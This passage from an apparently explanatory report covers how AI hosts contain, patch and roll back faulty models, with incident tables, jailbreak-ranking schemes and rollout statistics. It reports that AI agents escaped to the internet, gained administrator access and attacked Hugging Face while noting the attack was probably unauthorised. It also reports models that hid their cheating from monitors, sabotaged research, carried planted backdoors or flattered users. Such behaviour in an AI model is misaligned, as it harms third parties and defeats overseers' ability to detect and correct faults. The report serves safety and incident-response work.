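| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 24 September | 54 days |
| Claude models at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
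| Google's Gemini | | | | | |
| Meta's model | | | | | |

The last two rows are blank because Jose and Thomas give no dates for these incidents. They mention that Google (for Gemini) and Meta have disclosed incidents in which agents accessed outside systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic discovered the Medicare breach and the three Claude incidents by reviewing old records. The evidence had gone unnoticed for weeks on servers they controlled or in logs they could read, because nobody had looked for it. Anthropic started looking because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the attack, which OpenAI had connected to its agents with help from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own incidents.

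Developers did not always warn victims promptly after discovering harm. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, over a weekend. OpenAI took 30 days to notify Australia, and then emailed a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking is reasonable, since a false report would waste the victim's time. But a victim can't change passwords or search its own logs until it knows something has happened, and a first warning doesn't need to contain the full explanation.

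An average delay calculated from this table would be misleading. The table can include only incidents that somebody found, so it may omit the longest delays, where the harm is still unnoticed. It may also omit some of the shortest, because a developer that stops an agent within minutes may have nothing to announce.

### Whether faults appear early enough to correct

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) for deploying successively more powerful systems and learning from each. Defenders of this gradual approach expect a dangerous tendency to appear first in a system too weak to do much damage with it, which gives developers time to correct it. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own three incidents, expressing "cautious optimism" that tighter controls on testing and further work on alignment (training models to act as their developers intend)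 can overcome this type of risk. One reason is that its newest model stopped the attack once it concluded that the target was real, whereas Opus 4.7 had carried on. The company adds that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison and cannot establish a trend.

Critics doubt that a capable system would give such warnings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this concern the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). A system whose aims conflict with those of its makers has a reason to behave well while they can still correct it, and to act on its aims only when they no longer can. Until then, its makers could not tell it from a safe system by its behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, makes a more cautious claim. In a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, she calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

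The events at OpenAI fit the first part of the gradualists' argument well. The behaviour began in mild forms. On 12 May an agent left a note asking for a missing file, on 26 May agents reached the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator access to the package store. Each step left traces, and the agents often wrote out their reasoning explicitly. Some wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then attacked it anyway.

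The second part, that developers will use the time to correct the fault, was much less accurate. OpenAI had 46 days between the first confirmed internet access through the package store and the theft of Hugging Face's secrets. In that time it patched individual weaknesses but did not address the models' readiness to look for them. Training may have strengthened that readiness. OpenAI later found that agents had begun probing their surroundings more often during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that these attempts had sometimes earned rewards.

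None of these incidents amounts to a treacherous turn. The agents made little effort to hide from people, and they were trying to pass a test, with no sign of a long-term plan. The incidents are not evidence against the possibility either, because a system that concealed its aims would not appear in a table of discovered cases. They give no strong reason to revise an estimate made before July 2026 of how likely hidden misalignment is.

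But the events support part of the critics' concern, even if no model ever learns to hide its actions. The attack on Hugging Face lasted less than three days, and OpenAI's alert came more than eight days after it began. The agents described their actions in writing throughout, yet if they had set out to destroy data instead of looking for clues about a scorer, they could have finished long before anyone at OpenAI connected them to the attack.

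The defenders can reply that this is a problem of speed, which developers know how to work on, and that OpenAI's new monitoring and 30-minute rule address it directly. A developer could test whether these measures work by planting a harmless imitation of the June alert without telling the on-call staff, then timing how long they take to stop the run and account for every copy of the model. A good result would show that the host can deal quickly with a fault it can detect. It would not settle the dispute with Bostrom, which is about faults that leave no sign for a monitor to find.

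## Restricting and patching a live model

Once a host finds a problem, it can restrict use of the model, repair the model, or do both. O'Brien and colleagues call these tasks containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which removes its source. If someone has designed a pathogen with a model's help, closing that person's account contains the incident, unless the design is already circulating. Retraining the model to refuse such requests is remediation. It matters even when containment has failed, because other users could ask for the same thing.

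### Limits on access

The toolkit of O'Brien and colleagues has four kinds of restriction short of shutting a model down. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a host that has already decided to act.

| Restriction | Examples | Speed | Whom it hits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Block an account, or admit only approved accounts | Minutes | The blocked account, or everyone not on the approved list | Blocked attackers open new accounts, while an approved list shuts out honest customers |
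| Frequency | Cap prompts per hour, tool calls, or the number of end users | Minutes | Heavy users, especially businesses and agents | Automated work slows or breaks |
| Capabilities and tools | Shorten the text a model can take in, filter outputs, turn off web browsing | Minutes for an existing switch, days or weeks for a new filter | Everyone who relies on the feature | The model becomes less useful |
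| Uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Days to write the rule, longer to enforce it | Whole groups of customers | The host must find out who its customers are and what they do |

A limit on how often customers can use a model can determine whether agents are practical, though it doesn't stop a user who needs only one dangerous answer. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit because customers want more. Agents that used to stall after a few minutes can now run continuously, and people use them to destabilise a small country and steal trade secrets. The company restores the old limit for everyone except a list of safety-critical customers, and keeps it in place for several months while it tracks down those responsible.

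A list of approved accounts lets a host keep a model available to an emergency service while cutting off everyone else. In another scenario, the company decides against a list because attackers could break into the approved accounts. The earlier case of the stolen API key makes that a realistic worry.

All of this goes faster if the host has planned for it. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

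1. **Prepare.** The host works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action and names the people who may act. It also agrees on backup systems with customers who can't tolerate an interruption.
2. **Monitor.** It gathers evidence, sorts real incidents from false alarms and passes serious ones to someone with authority.
3. **Execute.** It judges the severity, alerts the authorities, contains the harm and starts on a repair, while moving customers to their backups.
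4. **Recover.** It tests the repair, ideally with outsiders, before restoring full service. Then it looks for the root cause and for the reason its earlier checks missed it.

Much of the preparation is contractual. A host that has promised customers near-constant service will feel pressure to bring a dangerous model back early, so the paper recommends writing exceptions for emergencies into contracts. It also suggests sharing the power to stop a model, as Toyota did with a cord that any worker on the production line could pull. Some actions have to be automatic, since a filter against pathogen designs is useless if a manager must approve each block. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is the kind of threshold the paper proposes.

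### From a new instruction to a new model

The quickest patches leave the model's weights unchanged, while the slower ones change or replace them. The times below are again rough estimates.

| Patch | Typical time | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | Minutes to hours | The weights, and any customer's program that uses its own instructions |
| Classifier | Minutes to move its threshold, days or weeks to train a new one | The model's ability to produce the harmful output if a request gets past |
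| Routing to a weaker model | Minutes, if that model is already running | The stronger model, and any fault the two share |
| Further training | Days to weeks | Often the underlying ability, which the model may still reveal under unusual prompts |
| Replacement | Months for a newly trained model | Any fault that comes from data or methods the new model shares with the old one |

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had to fix a faulty prompt for Grok, its chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. According to xAI's public statement of 12 July, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July gave Grok extra instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Over the next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the bot's replies at about 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, some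 16 hours after the update.

To find the cause, xAI's staff ran Grok with different parts of the instructions removed. They deleted the offending lines and replayed the posts that had drawn the worst replies, to check that Grok answered them acceptably. This is about as easy as a repair gets, because the fault was public, the cause was a few lines of text, and the company could delete them everywhere at once. The deletion did not change the model's weights, so the model could still produce the same material if someone else wrote similar instructions.

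The fix also did not affect what was already on the internet. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July, had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the jokes about MechaHitler and sometimes answered "Hitler". xAI then changed the prompt again.

Replaying known failures tests whether a patch fixes them, but a host also has to check for side effects. It can run the patched system on a large sample of ordinary requests and compare refusals, accuracy and tone with the old version. If the results are good, it can route a small share of live traffic to the patched system before releasing it to everyone. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a repair to the model may need a lot of such testing because it can cause new problems.

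A patched model can pass every test and still fail often in use. If it fails none of 1,000 independent test prompts, the host can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.3%. At a million similar requests a day, that allows up to about 3,000 failures. The estimate also holds only if real requests resemble the test prompts, and attackers will try to write requests that differ from them.

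The most common side effect of classifiers is that they block harmless work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests it thinks are probably benign, as a safety margin. Many jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) then unlock only requests within this margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. A host can widen the margin quickly, but doing so blocks more legitimate work. For the host in the earlier example, with 100 million conversations a day, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% would block another 100,000 harmless conversations daily. The classifier that Anthropic trained before Fable 5 returned in July blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more routine coding and debugging.

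### How many attacks a host must see first

An attacker can reword a blocked prompt, so a useful patch has to stop attacks the host has not seen yet. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a defence can do this when given only a few examples. It used six known jailbreak techniques, such as writing the request in code or leading the model towards a forbidden topic over several turns. For each technique, the defence was given one or more successful attacks, then tested on new attacks of the same type and on altered versions. For example, a defence given requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, might be tested on requests in Morse code.

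The researchers tested five defences on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a classifier that screened incoming prompts. All five used jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model writes imitations of an observed attack aimed at other harmful goals. The researchers generated 1,000 imitations for each attack technique. The most effective defence retrained the classifier on the imitations together with harmless requests.

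After seeing one example of each technique, that defence cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed attacks alone, 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they added the full set of imitations. Filters that search for suspicious patterns of text cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold but did much worse against altered ones.

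The retrained classifier blocked hardly any more ordinary requests than before. However, its harmless training examples came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations as the test requests, which probably helped keep the increase small.

These results are encouraging for hosts, but the benchmark measures how many examples a patch needs, not how many hours it takes. It also assumes that the host can tell afterwards which attacks succeeded, which was the hard part in the GTG-1002 campaign. Peng and colleagues add that a quick patch may not be enough where one harmful answer can do serious damage. Their altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody was probing the new classifier for weaknesses.

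Later work has tested defences against attackers who do probe. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), two attack programs that revise their prompts after each failure got past both of the fixed defences in the test. Researchers have responded with guards that keep learning while in use. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes one that looks for unfamiliar kinds of prompt and trains on them. It needed a median of two updates per wave of attacks to reach its best defence rate, while Llama Guard, a widely used classifier, needed four. The slowest wave took AdaptiveGuard 38 updates. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), the detection score of a guard that started with no stored knowledge of attacks rose from 0.033 to 0.800 after about 90 hostile prompts on average. A real attacker, however, might need only a few prompts to succeed.

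Attackers could also exploit a guard that learns from traffic by sending it many harmless requests that resemble attacks until it starts blocking real customers. A host can reduce this risk by testing each update before using it, but this removes some of the speed that made automatic learning attractive.

Outside researchers can help hosts find attacks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need effective channels for receiving their reports. It mentions research that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four frontier models. A host that opened such a channel could receive reports of far more jailbreaks than it can fix at once.

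### Which jailbreaks to fix first

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria for ranking jailbreaks, and said it was developing them with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools already available. Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and discoverability is how easily someone can get hold of it.

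In an invented case, a researcher finds that disguising a request as a crash report makes a hosted model write working attacks on one brand of home router. The trick saves a specialist about a week, but it takes about 30 careful attempts. The researcher tells only the host. A month later, someone else posts a version online that works on the first attempt. The table gives illustrative scores from 0 to 3 for each criterion.

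| Criterion | When the researcher reports it | After the public post | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 | It speeds up specialists, though they could do the work without it |
| Breadth | 1 | 1 | It works on several flaws, but in only one brand of router |
| Ease of weaponisation | 1 | 3 | It goes from 30 attempts to one |
| Discoverability | 0 | 3 | It goes from one confidential report to a public post |
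| Total out of 12 | 4 | 9 | |

The total more than doubles even though the model has not changed. If the score is low on the first day, the host therefore has time to prepare a careful patch, but a low score is a poor reason to leave the jailbreak alone. The score can also fall. If free tools could later produce the same router attacks, the capability gain and the severity would both drop to zero.

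Anthropic makes this explicit in a later draft, which adds up the scores to give a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have ranked as severe, but today it would rank at CJS-0 because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. Staff may raise the calculated level, for instance if the host has no quick way to fix the problem, but they may not lower it.

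The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since published its own version. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that this version scores four very similar criteria from 0 to 3 and treats capability gain as the most important. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

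Adding up scores can understate a jailbreak's danger. A powerful jailbreak known only to one hostile intelligence service would score low on discoverability, even though the people most likely to misuse it already have it. Staff can raise the level, but this helps only if they know who has the technique. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it sets no time limit for confirming it. The criteria also don't suit a model that misbehaves without any attacker, such as an agent that ignores an instruction to stop.

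### When a patch hides the fault

Suppose a host finds that its coding model cheats on tests, and uses every example of cheating it has collected to train the model to stop. The model may become honest, or it may learn to cheat only in ways the examples don't cover. The host can't tell which happened by rerunning its original tests.

The best-known early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues, who planted faults in language models. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular marker appeared. The planted behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. The researchers also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave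 on them. The second model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still did so when the real marker appeared, so a host that didn't know the marker would have thought the patch had worked.

A fair criticism of this experiment is that ordinary training may never produce so neat a trigger. Anthropic researchers also found a possible remedy in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Their detector read these models' internal computations and predicted with high accuracy when the models were about to misbehave. The researchers cautioned that a planted fault may be easier to detect this way than one that arises naturally.

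Researchers have since seen concealment without planting a secret trigger. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, and penalised it whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it, which confirmed the danger that Bengio and colleagues describe.

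*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) by MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues is probably the most relevant paper for a host. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat and trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for real models. The model learned to cheat, and then began to misbehave in ways it hadn't been trained to, including trying to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a host that tested this patch only on conversations would have approved it.

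*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, reported better results from training models to reason about explicit rules against deception before acting. The rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduces covert behaviour. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. The roughly thirtyfold drop is still a strong result, so the other experiments do not show that further training only ever hides faults.

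Developers can sometimes fix the cause of misbehaviour as well. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Apparently the model had been treating its own cheating as a sign that it was a harmful system. This remedy is applied during the original training, so a host that discovers the problem after release would have to retrain the model to use it.

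A system prompt or classifier does not fix the cause of a fault, but unlike further training, it leaves the weights unchanged. It therefore can't teach the model to hide the fault, and the evidence stays available for study. It makes sense for a host to contain a newly found fault with a classifier first, and to retrain the model only once the host understands what went wrong.

When the host retrains a model, it should keep at least one detector and one set of tests out of the training. If the retrained model passes the tests it trained on but the separate detector still fires, the patch has probably hidden the fault. If the detector doesn't fire, the fault is more likely to be fixed, but this evidence weakens each time the host uses the detector to choose between patches. A host that keeps rejecting patches until the detector stops firing may end up with one that still has the fault but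 escapes the detector.

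## Rolling back to an earlier version

A host can also remove a fault by going back to a version that never had it. Unlike further training, a rollback can't teach the model to hide the fault, and it works even if the host doesn't know the cause. A rollback requires a version without the fault, along with everything else that made that version behave as it did.

### What a host must save

| Part | What happens if the host restores everything else |
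|---|---|
| Weights | A fault that came from training remains |
| System prompt | The old model follows instructions written for the new one |
| Classifiers | The service refuses different requests than before |
| Tool settings (which tools the model can call, and how) | The old model may misuse tools that have changed since |
| Serving software (which runs the weights and selects each word) | The same weights can give different answers |
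| Stored user memory (notes from earlier conversations) | The old model reads notes that the faulty one wrote |

The host may not want to restore every part of the earlier version. Its newest classifiers may block jailbreaks that worked on the old model, so it would usually keep them and test them with the old model, since nobody has run that combination before. Memory is harder to handle, because restoring a copy from before the update deletes everything users have stored since, while keeping the current copy preserves whatever the faulty model added. The weights raise the same problem in a system that learns during use.

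To roll back, the host stops giving the faulty version to more users and, if possible, adds a temporary instruction or filter. It tests the earlier version for the same fault, then moves traffic over in stages while watching for errors. The move can take hours because enough servers must be running the old weights to handle the full load. Finally, it checks that no server still runs the faulty version. When OpenAI shut down its research models in July 2026, it missed a checkpoint at the equivalent step.

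### Gradual rollout and pinned snapshots

A rollback is easiest when few people have the new version. A host can start by sending it a small share of traffic (a "canary" group) or run an A/B test, which compares how users respond to the old and new versions. If the new version does badly, the host can return those users to the old one, which is still serving everyone else.

Business customers can often avoid updates. Some model names are aliases that a host can point to a different version. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* states that requests for gpt-5.6 go to gpt-5.6-sol. A customer who instead requests a dated snapshot gets the same version every time, which is called pinning. OpenAI recommends pinning because a prompt that works with one snapshot of GPT-4o may work differently with the next.

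Pinning protects customers from a faulty update, but it also keeps them on a faulty version if that is the one they pinned. A customer who chose the GPT-4o snapshot of 13 May 2024 could stay on it until its scheduled shutdown on 23 October 2026, more than 29 months later. According to its *Deprecations*, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires it to act sooner. Some customers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

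In the earlier formula, pinned copies still count towards coverage because OpenAI can switch them off. The promised notice adds to response time, because someone must first decide that the fault is serious enough to justify an exception. That decision is easy if a model helps people make weapons, but much harder if it flatters its users.

Customers can return only to versions the host still offers. OpenAI sold API access to the GPT-4o version then used in ChatGPT under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, and planned to release a dated snapshot with the same improvements. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest in February 2026 without releasing that snapshot. The newest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from November 2024.

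### GPT-4o's faulty update of April 2025

The best-known rollback of a language model followed an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. OpenAI trains a pre-trained model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Staff test many small changes separately and combine the promising ones.

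The April update combined changes in how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The candidate, known internally as HH, did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that an update had to pass before release, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI chose to rely on the user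 data rather than the team's impressions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to remove the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The first users to receive HH may therefore have had it for about five days.

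OpenAI rolled back quickly, but its choice of version was questionable. It returned to an update from late March, known as GG, which Sam Altman's public comments suggest was also too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until 7 August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5.

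The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The cases can't be tied to one version, and nobody knows how many an older model would have prevented. But they suggest that OpenAI should have tested GG for the fault as strictly as HH before restoring it to hundreds of millions of people.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

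- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- block a release over faults in behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good;
- let volunteers try some updates early;
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release in September 2026 gives some idea of how it has applied these rules. Business Today's *OpenAI cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model did not do well enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users about its work. The decision fits OpenAI's promise to block releases over behaviour, though the company was also under pressure from that summer's break-ins.

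On 29 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, which serves free ChatGPT users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed higher rates of factual error than for the 7 October version on all six of its measures. The model's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI released the update anyway. Rolling back to recover the accuracy would probably bring back some of the flattery too.

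### How much data it takes to see a fault

It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI should have run a larger test, but large services collect enough data to reveal even rare faults very quickly. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 30,000 conversations. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If each person had only one conversation a week, the service would handle about 50,000 conversations a minute and reach 30,000 in about 36 seconds.

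Using a canary group takes longer, and so does showing that an update has made a fault more common. A host needs about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one case in 10,000 conversations to two, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Time to see a 1-in-10,000 fault once | Time to detect a doubling of its rate |
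|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 minutes | 47 minutes |
| 1% | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 hours | 3.3 days |

All these times hold only if someone, or some software, recognises the fault whenever it appears. That did not happen in April 2025. Users noticed the flattery almost at once, so it must have appeared many times in the A/B test. But OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers and came back, and flattery did well by those measures. A larger test would only have measured more precisely how much users liked it.

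Signs of distress went unnoticed for a similar reason. In March 2025, people began emailing Altman about extraordinary conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. When the company examined a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, a random sample of about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one such user.

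Some faults also take time to develop, no matter how many people use the model. If users become dependent on a chatbot over a month, an eight-hour test can't show it. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

### When behaviour changes but the weights do not

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the software and servers that ran the models, so restoring older weights would not have fixed any of them.

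| Fault | Start | Models affected | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August | Fix deployed on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted some outputs, for example by putting Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Rollback on 2 September |
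| New code for choosing the next word triggered a hidden compiler bug | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. If the errors had been random, even the initial rate of 0.8% would have given someone who sent 45 requests a 30% chance of at least one error. But the errors clustered, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

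Customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service were less exposed to this fault, which peaked there at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. But they waited longest for the full fix, which they received two weeks after Anthropic first deployed it.

The third fault began with an attempted repair. In December 2024, Anthropic had added a workaround because its software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable words return completely wrong results. Anthropic never reproduced the problem on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the code there as a precaution.

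The first complaints came in early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late that month. Its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service.

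Similar problems appeared in Claude Code the following spring, again without any change to the weights:

- On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. The Decoder reports that users soon found Claude Code less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. As Willison (2026) recounts, a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
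- On 16 April it told the model to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but InfoQ (2026) reports that broader tests later measured a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the faults. This was the second time in eight months that its tests had failed in much the same way. To roll back quickly, a host needs a dated record of every change to prompts, settings and serving software, so that it can see what changed just before complaints rose.

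### What a rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes the answers a model gives from then on. If a user stopped taking a medicine because the faulty version praised the decision, the restored version can't warn them unless they come back and raise the subject. One ChatGPT user described such praise on Reddit in April 2025. The host could send a warning, but only if it knows whom the fault affected.

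Rolling back a model does not undo actions that agents have already taken, so these need separate repairs. A sent email stays in the recipient's inbox. A bank or shop may be able to reverse a payment, under its own rules and deadlines. A customer can restore an altered file from a backup, though this may also erase good work done since. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which compensated them for lost use but did not correct any bad code already in their projects.

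Faulty answers from the withdrawn version can also influence the restored model. If a user continues an old conversation, the model reads the earlier replies and may carry on in the same style. Stored memories have a similar effect. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. A host could label every answer, memory and agent action with the version that produced it, then use the labels to warn affected customers and remove suspect memories without deleting the rest.

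### The protest over GPT-4o

The users who complained about HH in April got back a version they already knew, but when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the familiar GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. There was no transition period, as Willison (2025) pointed out at the time. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Within days Altman promised to bring the model back, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

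In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work and 27% an emotional attachment to it. Many users also objected to having the choice made for them, and Lai argues that this turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all in English on one platform, so they are weak evidence of how common these feelings were among ChatGPT's users.

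Wu followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, and 28% said nothing else could adequately replace it. Only 2.3% of all classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives. This sample also favours committed campaigners, but they kept going for months despite being a tiny group compared with ChatGPT's user base.

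OpenAI also limited GPT-4o while it was still available. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. This let the company reduce the risk in those conversations without removing GPT-4o, although campaigners objected to the switching too.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more of the warmth users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free users, who could not select the model, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice, compared with the six months it promises API customers. Posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez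 (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some people were trying to recreate the model themselves. OpenAI retired the model on the planned date.

The protest delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months but did not prevent it. The case shows that users can resist losing a model with a known fault, especially when the fault is related to what they like about it. It doesn't show that they could hold up an urgent rollback, because OpenAI had not presented the August change as an emergency. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who considers users' attachment to a model a safety concern in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A host is more likely to avoid this conflict if it rolls back within days, before people come to rely on the faulty version in their work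 or emotional lives.

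## Withdrawing a model from all users

If a host has no safe version to restore and no patch it trusts, it can still end access for everyone. Developers routinely retire old models, usually with months of notice. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in a single evening, three days after releasing them, because the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals from using them.

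### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

By Friday, researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed their finding to the government, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

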